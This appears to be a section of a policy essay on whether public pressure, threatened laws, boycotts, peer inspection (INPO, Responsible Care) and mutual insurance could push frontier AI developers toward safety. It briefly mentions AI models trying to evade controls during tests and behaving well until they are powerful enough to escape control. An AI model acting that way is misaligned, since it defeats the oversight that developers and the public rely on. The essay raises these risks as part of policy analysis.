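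A damaged image can still be expensive in individual cases. In 1991 the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel announced that it would not employ gay people, and activists responded with protests and a boycott. Sales showed no sign of falling, but the share price dropped 26% below its expected level within a month, and shareholders later proposed a resolution to change the policy. The Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports King's finding that a boycotted company's share price dropped by nearly 1% for each day of national newspaper coverage. Other tactics may worry investors more directly. *Through the mud or in the boardroom* (2015) found that protests and boycotts were associated with media attention, while lawsuits and shareholder votes were associated with investors' sense of risk.

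Boycotts sometimes change what companies do. King (2008), in *A political mediation model of corporate response to social movement activism*, used newspaper reports on American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 to study which targets gave in. Boycotts were more likely to succeed if they attracted a lot of media attention, especially against companies whose reputation and sales had already suffered. King's *Can Citizen Campaigns and Voluntary Standards Make Businesses Socially Responsible?* (2013) reports that about a quarter of boycotts that receive some national coverage win a public concession. The rate for all boycotts is presumably lower, since most boycotts without national coverage are unlikely to win anything.

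Companies can also respond to a boycott by changing the subject to their good works. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, counted press releases about good works, such as disaster relief and support for education, in the six months before and after a boycott began. In each of 221 cases, they matched the boycotted firm with one of similar size and reputation that had issued a similar number of these releases. The boycotted firms' average rose from 2.4 releases to 3.4, while the other firms' average fell slightly. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12% higher rate of these releases. None of the releases after a boycott mentioned it. The boycotted firms were no more likely to announce donations than before, and the donations were no larger.

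An AI company facing criticism can do the same by announcing a grant for schools or a medical project. This costs much less than changing how it trains its models, and the company doesn't have to admit that its critics have a point.

Boycotts can also weaken a company politically. *Blacklisted Businesses* found that after a boycott, politicians returned a larger share of the target's campaign contributions, Congress invited it to testify less often, and it won fewer government contracts. Such a company would find it harder to argue against a new law, but its rivals' lobbyists would still be welcome and might make the same argument.

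### How a threatened law changes the calculation

A regulatory threat, the prospect of a costly law if firms do not improve on their own, can influence a company that doesn't care about its image. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Segerson and Miceli modeled a regulator and a polluter who bargain over a voluntary agreement while a legislature may pass a law.

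The polluter compares the cost of the agreement with the expected cost of waiting, which is the cost of the law multiplied by the probability that it passes. If the law would cost 100 and has a 30% chance of passing, the polluter will accept any agreement that costs up to 30. A weak threat therefore produces a weak agreement. The public may still get good value, since an agreement can let the polluter find the cheapest way to cut emissions, and spending 30 that way can achieve more than 30% of what the law would.

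A single polluter has no rivals who could free ride, unlike the firms in the previous section's five-firm example. Each of those firms can adopt a safeguard that costs it 4, and every adoption saves each of the five firms 2 in losses from backlash. Now suppose a legislature is considering a law that would cost each firm 9. If all five firms adopt the safeguard, the legislature drops the law. Otherwise, the law passes with probability *p*.

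| Other firms that adopt | Payoff from adopting | Payoff from holding out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 − 9*p* | −9*p* |
| 1 | −9*p* | 2 − 9*p* |
| 2 | 2 − 9*p* | 4 − 9*p* |
| 3 | 4 − 9*p* | 6 − 9*p* |
| 4 | 6 | 8 − 9*p* |

If the other four adopt, the fifth firm gets 6 by joining them and 8 − 9*p* by holding out. Joining is better when 9*p* is greater than 2, which means *p* is above about 22%. At 30%, holding out yields only 5.3. The law doesn't have to be likely for joining to be better, because the firm gains only 2 by holding out and risks losing 9.

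The threat doesn't change a firm's best choice in the other rows. If at least one other firm refuses, the law may pass whatever this firm does, and it is better off by 2 if it doesn't adopt. Universal refusal is therefore stable even at a high *p*, so a threat of this kind can sustain an agreement but can't start one. At 50%, each firm can expect to lose 4.5 if nobody adopts and to gain 6 if everybody does, but no firm can move from one outcome to the other alone.

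This creates a role for a convenor who gets the firms to commit at the same time. The convenor can ask each firm to sign a pledge that takes effect only if all five sign. Signing is then safe, because a firm that signs while another refuses doesn't have to adopt the safeguard. If the other four have signed, the last firm gets 6 by signing and −9*p* by refusing and blocking the agreement, so it would rather sign even if *p* is zero. The threat matters later, when a firm could drop the safeguard while the others keep theirs, and *p* has to be above 22% to prevent this.

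Such a pledge works only if the firms believe that one refusal will end it. Four adopters would still gain 4 each before any law, so they might go ahead without the fifth. A firm that expects this may refuse to sign and hope to gain the 8.

The threat of legislation also has to depend on what the firms do. If they expect the law to pass whether or not they all adopt common rules, adopting them won't help the firms avoid it. Legislators therefore need a credible threat to act and a credible promise to hold back if the firms adopt the rules. A very angry public may not let them keep that promise, and the result would then be a law without a voluntary agreement.

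A breach that nobody notices doesn't make the law any more likely. If legislators detect only half of all breaches, the expected loss from cheating is halved, and *p* has to exceed 44% to prevent it. Outside inspection of AI models would therefore make a given threat more effective, even if the inspectors had no power to punish.

A law would also cost some companies less than others. If a large developer could comply cheaply and would lose only 3, it would keep to the agreement only if *p* were above 67%. A company that expects the law to hurt its rivals more than itself may want it to pass. In the example, the agreement fails if any firm leaves, so the threat of a law isn't enough if it persuades only four out of five developers to stay.

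Legislators could accept less than full participation. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that must meet a joint emissions target or face a tax. They found that some firms have a reason to take part even though others free ride. In the five-firm example, suppose the legislature drops the law if any three firms adopt. Each of the three then gains 2 and each outsider gains 6, as in the earlier bargain among three firms. If one of the three quits, it gets 4 − 9*p*, so it stays as long as *p* is above 22%, the same threshold as when all five must adopt. A partial agreement is better than none, but it offers little protection if a single careless developer could cause a disaster.

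So far *p* has been a fixed number, but in practice companies try to change it. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) treats the probability that a law passes as the outcome of a political contest. All five firms would be better off with a threat strong enough to sustain the agreement, which gives them 6 each, than with no threat and no agreement, which gives them nothing. But a firm that expects its rivals to keep their word would do even better if the threat disappeared, because it could hold out and collect 8. Such a firm may sign a safety pledge while paying lobbyists to defeat the law whose threat sustains the pledge.

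What AI companies say about regulation can change with the political climate. According to Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for AI regulation in 2023 but saw no need for it when he testified again in May 2025. By then, a president who favored fewer rules had taken office. Brookings also argues that public alarm about new technologies, from cars to the internet, has usually led to regulation eventually. That may be true, but companies act on laws they might face in the next few years, and regulation can take longer than that to arrive.

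Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that firms respond to the threat of regulation before any law passes. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, used membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely new regulation was, and found that an increase in the threat led firms to release fewer toxic chemicals. This measure is indirect, because places where more people join conservation groups may also have more neighbors who complain, more customers who care and more lawyers willing to sue, and any of these could have led firms to cut their releases. American factories also have to report their toxic releases publicly, so outsiders could see which firms were improving, while AI safety work is much harder to measure.

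### Can companies buy off the demand for a law?

Companies that improve to avoid a law may do just enough to make the law's supporters give up. This is called pre-emptive self-regulation, and it is the main objection to relying on threats of legislation. A safety agreement that looks like the first result of public pressure may end that pressure.

Maxwell and colleagues describe the process as a way for firms to deter the public from entering politics. Suppose a strict AI law would be worth 10 to the public, but people would have to spend 6 on campaigning to get it. They would campaign and come out 4 ahead. If the companies first adopt safeguards worth 5 to the public, the law would add only another 5, which is less than the campaign would cost. People would then not campaign and would come out 5 ahead instead of 4, and the companies would avoid a stricter law.

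Both sides gain in this case, and *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, even counting the costs of influencing policy. But the public's share of the gain depends on how easily it can organize. If the campaign would cost 9 instead of 6, the companies could prevent it with safeguards worth only a little more than 1. Americans who dislike AI are hard to organize, so their campaigns are likely to be expensive, and the companies may not have to offer them much.

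The example also assumes that people know what the safeguards are worth. If they think a promise is worth 5 when it is really worth 1, they will stay home and be worse off than if they had campaigned.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether modest promises have this effect in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, the three groups that usually demand environmental regulation. According to Malhotra's (2019) summary, people first said how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks, then read about voluntary measures and answered again. Companies used 70% recycled plastic in the strong version and 30% in the weak version, and either all or half of the companies in the industry took part.

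All three groups became less keen on strict rules, even when the voluntary measures were modest. The researchers used the results to simulate political contests over regulation. Without self-regulation, supporters of strict rules won 68% of the time. They won 4% of the time if every company took the strong measure and 16% if every company took the weak one. Programs that only half the companies joined made much less difference. People cared more about how many companies took part than about what the companies did.

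An agreement among all the AI developers could head off a law while requiring little of them, which is a problem for anyone who hopes for such an agreement. In the five-firm example, the legislature drops the law because all five firms take part. Malhotra and colleagues' results suggest that the public is also easiest to satisfy when everyone takes part, and that a weak promise can be enough. Companies that understand this have a good reason to sign something together and to keep its demands low. One developer that adopts strict safeguards alone would probably weaken support for a law less than five developers that adopt easy ones.

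The effect may be smaller for AI than in the experiments. People answered minutes after reading about the measures, before any company could break its promise, and most of them probably had no strong feelings about packaging firms. Americans who distrust AI companies may also discount their promises. But this distrust sustains demand for a law only if people hear about the promises and remember to doubt them, which is hard to expect when they rank AI well below the cost of living as a concern.

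Delay is another danger. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models boycotts, self-regulation and government rules together, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. Online privacy in the United States, whose history Volden and Wiseman recount, may be an example. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, the agency responsible for consumer protection, told Congress that self-regulation might be enough. It still favored self-regulation in 1999 but recommended a law in 2000. The Clinton administration preferred to leave the matter to the industry. Writing in 2012, Volden and Wiseman thought this had worked well because tens of millions of Americans felt safe enough to shop online. That is a fairly lenient test of privacy, since people can feel safe while companies collect far more about them than they realize.

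Supporters of voluntary codes reply that a code can later become law. A code gives legislators a text to start from and shows that companies can afford to comply. It can also divide the industry, because firms that have kept their promises may lobby for the law they once wanted to avoid. If four of the five firms in the example have adopted the safeguard, each of the four gains 4. A law that made the fifth adopt it too would raise this to 6, at no extra cost to the four.

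Two studies published together in 2019 found that when companies announced a change in their practices, public support for a law requiring the same practices could rise, although the effect depended on people's politics. This seems to conflict with the findings of Malhotra and colleagues, but they asked about rules much stricter than what the companies had offered, while the 2019 studies measured support for laws that would make every company do what some were already doing. A voluntary code may therefore help to pass a law about as strict as the code itself, but make a stricter law less likely.

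If so, the contents of the first code matter a lot, because later laws may not go far beyond it. A private standard can also become part of the law and still fail. In 2001 American bank regulators tied how much capital banks had to hold to the grades that private credit-rating agencies gave the banks' investments. Banks could shop around for an agency that would give them a good grade, and the agencies were under pressure to give one. When large numbers of loans failed a few years later, many banks didn't have enough capital to cover their losses.

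King concludes from similar problems with voluntary standards for working conditions and the environment that private efforts probably work best when they supplement government enforcement, and that activists who put all their energy into private efforts may weaken the public's ability to restrain companies in the long run. For AI, this means that campaigners who win a joint promise from companies should keep asking for legislation. But if they ask too loudly, the companies may decide the promise has gained them nothing and stop keeping it.

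### Does hostility help when particular measures fail?

Some people who worry about AI safety argue that public hostility is useful even if most of the bills, protests and lawsuits it inspires come to nothing. They think public opinion is better at stopping things than at starting them. A company that knows it is unpopular has to assume that some city council, state attorney general or senator in a close race will try to make a name by opposing it. It also knows that its next mistake will hurt it more than the same mistake would hurt a popular company. As a precaution, it may spend more on safety, or at least on public relations.

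The argument has two further parts. Employees who see something dangerous are more likely to speak up if they expect the public to take their side. And when companies feel obliged to make responsible-sounding statements, critics can hold them to those statements. ExxonMobil resisted for years before it published reports on climate risk in 2018, under pressure from investors. Critics can quote such reports against the company, even if the reports don't change how much oil it sells.

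All of this is plausible, but much of it is hard to measure because companies don't announce projects they dropped out of fear. But in the five-firm example, hostility that raises *p* from 5% to 15% makes every company a little more nervous without leading any of them to keep a common agreement, because the threshold is 22%. Extra pressure may have almost no effect on cooperation until it is quite strong, and then have a large effect all at once.

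Failed measures can also lower *p*. If a popular bill dies without a vote, companies learn that public anger has little influence in that legislature, whereas after a bill loses by two votes, they learn that the next one might pass.

Hostility could instead succeed and produce bad rules. People who want to slow AI down sometimes suggest that campaigners talk about jobs and surveillance, which worry more people, instead of extinction. But rules that address those concerns may not make the most capable models any safer. Some critics believe that AI is useless and that companies exaggerate its abilities to attract investors. They have no reason to support safety tests for dangerous models, since they don't expect any model to be dangerous. Poorly informed attacks may also push some AI users to support faster development, though it isn't clear that this has happened on a large scale.

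A threat works because the law would be costly to the companies, whether or not it would also make AI safer. A clumsy law that cost each firm 9 would hold the five-firm agreement together as well as a careful one. But threats sometimes have to be carried out, and the public would then have to live with the clumsy law. Legislators who want to use public anger as leverage are therefore better off threatening a law they would be happy to pass.

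## Why did nuclear operators police one another when chemical companies did not?

The threat of legislation and a shared bad reputation have led whole industries to write their own safety rules. In the United States, nuclear plant operators did so after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and chemical companies did so after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, in 1984. In 2011 Bob Graham, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, held up both industries as models for offshore drilling, according to NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), a nuclear industry blog. But the nuclear program was much stronger. Nuclear operators inspected one another and put real pressure on the worst performers. Chemical companies mostly assessed themselves, and researchers who measured their pollution found no benefit from the program.

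### How nuclear operators watch one another

After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, President Jimmy Carter set up a panel, which recommended a new industry body to promote safety, according to Claims Journal (2010). Plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. The accident had hurt all of them. Investors marked down electric utilities in general, and the American nuclear industry stopped expanding for more than three decades, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. INPO's founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted by Barnett and King from Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the organization, *Hostages of Each Other*).

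A shared reputation can also make companies want to hide one another's faults. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out. Other nuclear operators pressed for a settlement, and the two sides abruptly ended the case out of court. Trout (2025) tells this story in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* but still considers INPO an unusually effective example of self-regulation.

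INPO sends teams to inspect every plant, and operators lend it engineers. At the end of a visit, the team meets the operator's chief executive and gives them its written findings. In the 1980s INPO also rated each plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). An operator with a bad rating could expect an earlier inspection next time and extra visits before then. INPO normally kept its ratings from the public. But Rees describes a yearly meeting where chief executives learned how every plant had done, so an executive with a bad plant had to face others whose businesses it endangered.

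Two other institutions make this pressure harder to ignore. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its policyholders, sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to help set their premiums. Its insurance is therefore what Olson called a selective incentive, a benefit that only members can get. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants, can close them. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown.

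### What happened at Peach Bottom

The history of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much peer pressure can achieve without a regulator. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described it in a January 1988 letter to a board committee of the plant's operator, the Philadelphia Electric Company. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining and told the chief executive. They came back a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant the lowest rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and in April 1986 he traveled to Philadelphia to raise further concerns in private. After another inspection in October 1986, INPO raised the rating slightly, to 4.

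Five months later the NRC closed the plant, having confirmed that operators sometimes slept on duty or left the control room unattended (Stello 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). INPO's inspectors had noticed bad attitudes among the staff but had apparently missed the sleeping operators, since Pate's chronology doesn't mention them before the shutdown.

INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. The company's managers blamed the operators and submitted a recovery plan that dealt mainly with the plant. Pate told the board committee that the underlying problems were at headquarters and that any improvements were unlikely to last. In September 1987 INPO put the plant back in the lowest category. When managers resisted showing INPO the records of their internal investigation, Pate insisted. The records included reports of video games, rubber-band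 fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, according to TMIA (2019), a local campaign group. In August the NRC imposed a $1.25 million fine, the largest in its history, and the company decided not to contest it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The shutdown was probably a much heavier penalty. In October, when the NRC published its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), it was still evaluating the plan.

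Trout credits INPO with forcing out the company's two top executives by leaking damaging information to the NRC. But the company sent Pate's letter to the agency itself, with a note from Austin saying that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". Whether or not INPO leaked anything, it had been complaining for more than two years before the shutdown, and the company had responded with improvement plans that didn't work. It was the NRC that had the power to act on the problems INPO had noticed.

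It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made nuclear power. No American commercial reactor has had another meltdown since 1979, but meltdowns were rare before INPO existed, so their absence is weak evidence. Federal rules also became stricter after Three Mile Island and may account for part of any improvement. Researchers can't compare members with outsiders either, because nearly every operator joined at about the same time. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this problem is common in concentrated industries. In 2010, Pate and INPO's chief executive told the oil spill commission that self-regulation had transformed the industry, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, but they were judging their own organization.

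### How chemical companies answered Bhopal

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, while the unfavorable share rose from 40% to 58%. King and Lenox cite these figures from the industry's trade association. They also cite industry polls in which only people living within a few miles of a chemical plant distinguished one company from the rest, a clear sign that the companies shared a single reputation, or "reputation commons".

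On 3 December 1984 a toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, more than any other industrial accident on record. Insurers became wary of anything connected with chemicals, including businesses that posed no danger to the public. A vice president of Dow Chemical later recalled that companies had learned from Bhopal that an excellent safety record would not protect them from someone else's accident. The opinion figures cover the whole decade, so they don't show how much of the decline Bhopal caused.

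Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1985. The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the program in October 1989 and made it compulsory for members. The association had about 180 members a decade later. The program had ten guiding principles and six codes. One code covered emergency planning and relations with the local community, and the others covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport and the safe use of products. The six codes listed more than 100 management practices in total.

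The codes required companies to adopt certain practices but not to achieve particular results. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste but set no minimum size for them. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment, which no outsider had to check. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled a company for breaking the codes.

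### What the program did to pollution

King and Lenox tested the program with pollution reports from 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Since 1987, the government has required American factories above a certain size to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals by how toxic they are, estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and type, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

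Large, well-known companies were more likely to take part, as Olson's theory would predict, because they had the most to lose from a bad industry reputation. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to take part. King and Lenox found no evidence that members reduced pollution faster than other companies, and some evidence that they reduced it more slowly. The evidence of slower progress disappeared when they compared each company only with itself over time, but few companies joined or left during the study, so that comparison relied on few cases.

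Pollution from the industry as a whole fell by almost half over the period, but improvement sped up after 1990 only among companies outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned critics' attention toward non-members, who then had to work harder.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger questioned this evidence because companies had chosen whether to join. The program would look less effective than it was if companies joined because they found it hard to cut pollution, and more effective if they joined when they were about to clean up anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also doubted the production figures King and Lenox had used to estimate plant size. Plants whose output fell by 20% were supposed to report a ratio of 0.8, but some might have entered 8 or 80.

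The researchers looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership costs Dow less because it already has to do part of the work. Dow is then more likely to join and bring all its plants into the program. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to reduce pollution at a plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner when their owners join for such reasons, the program probably caused the improvement.

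Joining the program did not make plants cleaner. In an early version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants did no better on average than comparable plants outside the program. In some calculations, their toxic air pollution, adjusted for the number of employees, was 7% to 9% higher. In the final version, which covered 3,278 plants, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while pollution from all plants was falling by about 4% a year.

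The method assumes that a company doesn't use what it learns at one plant to clean up another, which is questionable. But if Dow did apply lessons from New Jersey in Louisiana, the program would look better than it was, so this flaw can't explain the bad result. A more serious weakness is that the number of employees is only a rough guide to how much a plant produces.

King and Lenox suggest that a company might pollute more after promising to pollute less because membership works like insurance. A company that is sued can cite the program as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Before the program, critics could also learn something from how each company responded to pressure. Once all members had adopted the same codes, it was harder to tell which of them meant it. A careless company could therefore join, face less pressure and spend less on pollution control.

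### How a reputation can recover without less harm

Responsible Care did work in one respect. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents that killed or injured someone at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. For each accident, they measured how the shares of other companies with chemical operations performed against expectations over the next five days. The sample included 735 companies.

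Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of the program, then became negligible. Barnett and King found no good evidence that the later drop was due to investors forgetting about Bhopal.

The improvement came because accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry than before. Companies outside the program benefited as much as members did. Members were therefore paying for a benefit they shared with free riders, which is hard to explain with Olson's theory. Some scholars think large chemical companies used their buying power to make suppliers join, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

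Barnett and King think communication explains the improvement. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising and helped companies respond quickly after accidents. People who already know what can go wrong at a plant learn less from an accident there, so they are less likely to conclude that every other plant is dangerous. One city manager was less afraid of an Exxon plant after touring it, but still expected industry to have accidents. Barnett and King did not measure how much companies communicated, so their results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

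Such reassurance isn't necessarily dishonest. Some people may have feared chemical plants more than they needed to, and a quick response to an accident can prevent injuries. None of the three studies measured whether members had fewer accidents, so the program may have made plants safer in ways that pollution figures don't capture. But investors stopped punishing the industry for its members' accidents without any sign that members polluted less, and the public was angry partly about pollution.

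King and Lenox offer a reason why chemical companies could use publicity in place of cleaner plants. Pollution hurt the companies mainly when it made people angry, and publicity could reduce that anger. Fishers who overfish, by contrast, have fewer fish to catch, and publicity will not bring the fish back. AI developers could also rely on publicity. They could publish long safety documents, invite legislators to visit and explain every incident promptly without building their models any differently.

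### Whether outside checks fixed the program

The chemical association eventually became stricter. Barnett and King report that it disciplined some members for lax behavior, partly because researchers had published articles suggesting the program did not reduce pollution. From 2002 it also required members to be certified by independent auditors. Public data made this change possible, because anyone could compare members with non-members without the association's permission.

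The pollution studies can't show whether certification worked, because their data end in 1996 and 2001. Certification should have made it harder for companies to claim to follow the codes while ignoring them. But the codes set no targets for emissions, so a company could pass its audit with an excellent procedure for planning waste reductions and still reduce very little. Independent audits of AI companies would have the same problem if they checked only whether a developer had followed its own safety policy, however weak that policy was.

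### Which differences matter for AI

The two industries differed in several ways that could explain why one policed itself better than the other.

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Several dozen, nearly all in INPO | About 1,500, with 130 to 160 in the program | A handful |
| Competition | Weak | Strong | Very strong |
| Who checked | Inspectors from an industry safety body | Each company itself until 2002 | Mostly the developers and testers they choose |
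| Insurance | A mutual tied to inspections | Ordinary insurers | Ordinary insurers, with most catastrophes excluded |
| Regulator | Could close a plant | Did not enforce the codes | No operating license to suspend |

AI developers have the advantage that the heads of all the leading companies are few enough to meet in one room. But meetings alone don't produce discipline. The chemical association held thousands of them a year, and leading companies could use them to press the laggards. Responsible Care still did not succeed at reducing pollution, though the National Commission considered it a success and credited this kind of peer pressure.

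Competition is a much bigger obstacle. In the 1980s most American electric utilities had local monopolies, and regulators set their prices. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a neighboring one, and it could teach other operators a safer way to run a reactor without helping a competitor. AI developers are direct rivals, and their knowledge of how to make a model safe can be hard to separate from their knowledge of how to make it more capable. An INPO inspector on loan from another utility was a colleague, but an Anthropic engineer inspecting OpenAI could take what they learned back to a competitor, so AI inspectors would probably have to come from outside the industry.

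It also matters who sees a company's failures. Chemical companies had to publish their toxic releases, while INPO kept its ratings private. INPO still put more pressure on its members because its inspectors understood what they saw and reported it to people who could act. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can both judge companies and punish them. AI has few such outsiders because most experts work for the developers.

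Failure is most visible when customers fear for their own lives. In the 1950s only 20% of Americans were willing to fly, according to the National Commission, and there were 14 or 15 major airline accidents a year. By 1991 there were four or five a year, although airlines operated at least ten times as many flights. Aircraft makers had to reduce crashes to attract more passengers, and advertising could not have hidden them. An AI developer could much more easily hide a model's attempt to evade controls during an internal test.

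Who runs the scheme also matters. The chemical association began as a group that protected its members from harmful regulation, and it kept lobbying for them while it ran Responsible Care. The oil industry's main lobby, the American Petroleum Institute, had a similar conflict. It wrote voluntary safety standards for offshore drilling and for years opposed federal efforts to make a safety management system compulsory. The government imposed one in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. INPO was a separate body whose job was safety. An AI industry group that lobbies legislators shouldn't also decide whether its members are safe.

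The regulator was probably the most important difference. The NRC gave operators a reason to listen to INPO, and it stepped in when one of them didn't. Environmental agencies could punish chemical companies for breaking pollution laws, but they had no role in enforcing the industry's own codes, which went further than the law. Frontier developers don't need a federal license to train a model, so an industry inspector who found a lapse as serious as operators asleep in a control room would have no agency to call that could switch the model off. Publicity might help if the danger were easy to explain, but a developer could dispute the finding and keep the model running.

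### Could AI developers insure one another?

Trout proposes modeling AI insurance on the nuclear industry's. A law would require the few frontier developers to carry insurance against specific catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or causing critical infrastructure to fail. Each policy would have to cover at least about $2 billion. Developers could not comply by buying policies from their own subsidiaries, as large corporations often do. Trout works for a company that insures AI and therefore has an interest in the idea, though the company did not pay for the research.

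Ordinary insurers are reluctant to cover frontier AI developers. They usually exclude harms from war, nuclear material and failures of critical infrastructure, and some have begun to exclude AI as well. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of coverage, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Trout expects no offers much above $500 million. The largest developers could afford a $2 billion policy, which would cost $200 million a year even at the 10% rate.

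Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual. If they failed to agree on one, the government would force insurance companies to provide the coverage jointly, at a higher price. This is another regulatory threat, except that no developer could avoid paying by staying out of the agreement.

If AI developers formed a mutual insurer, an accident at one would hurt the others' finances as well as their reputations. Suppose five developers each own a fifth of the mutual, and an accident at one leads to a $2 billion claim. If the mutual has no insurance of its own, each developer loses $400 million. The four that did nothing wrong lose $1.6 billion between them, so they have a strong reason to inspect the fifth beforehand. The mutual's staff could do the inspections, so the developers would not have to send their own engineers into a rival's offices.

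But the developer that caused the accident also pays only $400 million instead of $2 billion, so with insurance it has less reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard. The mutual can counter it by charging careless members more, making them pay part of each claim or refusing to cover them. If the law requires insurance, a refusal could stop a developer from operating, which would give the mutual some of the power the NRC had at Peach Bottom.

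All this depends on the mutual being able to tell who is careless. Insurers have almost no record of AI catastrophes to estimate the risk from. Trout concedes that they would probably have to set prices by crude measures, such as the size of a developer's operations and the industries that use its products. A developer would then pay higher premiums for releasing a powerful model widely, which might slow it down, but would save little by making the model safer. The mutual could also require specific precautions as a condition of coverage, as some insurers do with computer security.

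A mutual could even hold safety standards down. In many lawsuits, a company is liable only if it was less careful than is usual in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer to keep the usual standard low, because a member that adopts better safeguards makes the others look negligent. To fix this, Trout proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. That would require another change in the law, which developers would have good reason to fight.

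Insurance also can't deal with the worst risks. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and nobody can collect on a policy after human extinction. Trout hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make the largest ones less likely. That seems reasonable where the causes are similar, as when someone uses a model to help make a weapon. It is less convincing for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape control, since smaller accidents might give no warning of it.

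The nuclear record gives the idea mixed support. Insurance did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, though operators already had it from a company that now employs nuclear engineers and inspects plants. Since 1975, federal law had also required operators to help pay for a major accident at anyone's plant, but only after it happened. They created INPO and their own mutual insurer only after Three Mile Island. Trout argues that AI developers could organize before a disaster if a law made them pay premiums in advance. Few voters angry about electricity bills or jobs are likely to ask for such a law.

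## When has public pressure led to ratings, binding contracts or the withdrawal of a product?

Nuclear operators and chemical companies responded to public anger with their own safety programs. The results were quite different in other industries. American video-game makers agreed to print age ratings on their boxes, clothing brands signed a contract that trade unions could enforce against them, and European supermarkets dropped genetically modified food. In all three cases, much of the pressure on producers came from companies between them and the public that had their own reputations to protect and could refuse to buy.

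### Video games: a rating that shops enforced

People objected to specific content in video games. In *Mortal Kombat*, players could finish off an opponent by tearing out his heart, and in *Night Trap*, hooded men attacked young women with a tool for draining their blood. Parents couldn't tell from the box what a game contained.

*Coalition To Develop Rating System for Video Games* (Walsh, 1993) reports that game makers and retailers promised a common rating system on 9 December 1993, the day of a hearing with Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl. Nintendo and Sega, the two largest producers, then attacked each other in front of the senators. Nintendo had cut some of the gore from its version of *Mortal Kombat* and objected when Sega defended violent games as meant for adults. Sega, which had been labeling its own games since September, answered criticism of its toy pistol by pulling out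 a Nintendo accessory that looked like a bazooka.

Both companies faced the same threat of a law. "If you don't do something about it, we will," Kohl told the hearing. The senators' bill, the *Video Game Rating Act of 1994*, would have created a five-member federal commission. For the first year, the commission would only have helped the industry develop voluntary ratings. After that, it could have ordered companies to tell buyers about violence and sex in their games. If it found the voluntary system good enough, it would have closed down 90 days later. A regulatory threat depends on a promise to hold back if the industry acts, and the bill put that promise in writing. The bill would also have exempted joint work on ratings from antitrust law, but not agreements to boycott anyone.

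Retailers made a more immediate threat. At a second hearing in March 1994, Wal-Mart, Toys R Us and Babbage's promised not to stock unrated games the following Christmas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Video Game Industry Vows to Develop Rating System* (1994). A publisher that ignored the senators might have avoided consequences if its rivals did enough to satisfy them, but Wal-Mart would turn away an unrated game however many others had ratings.

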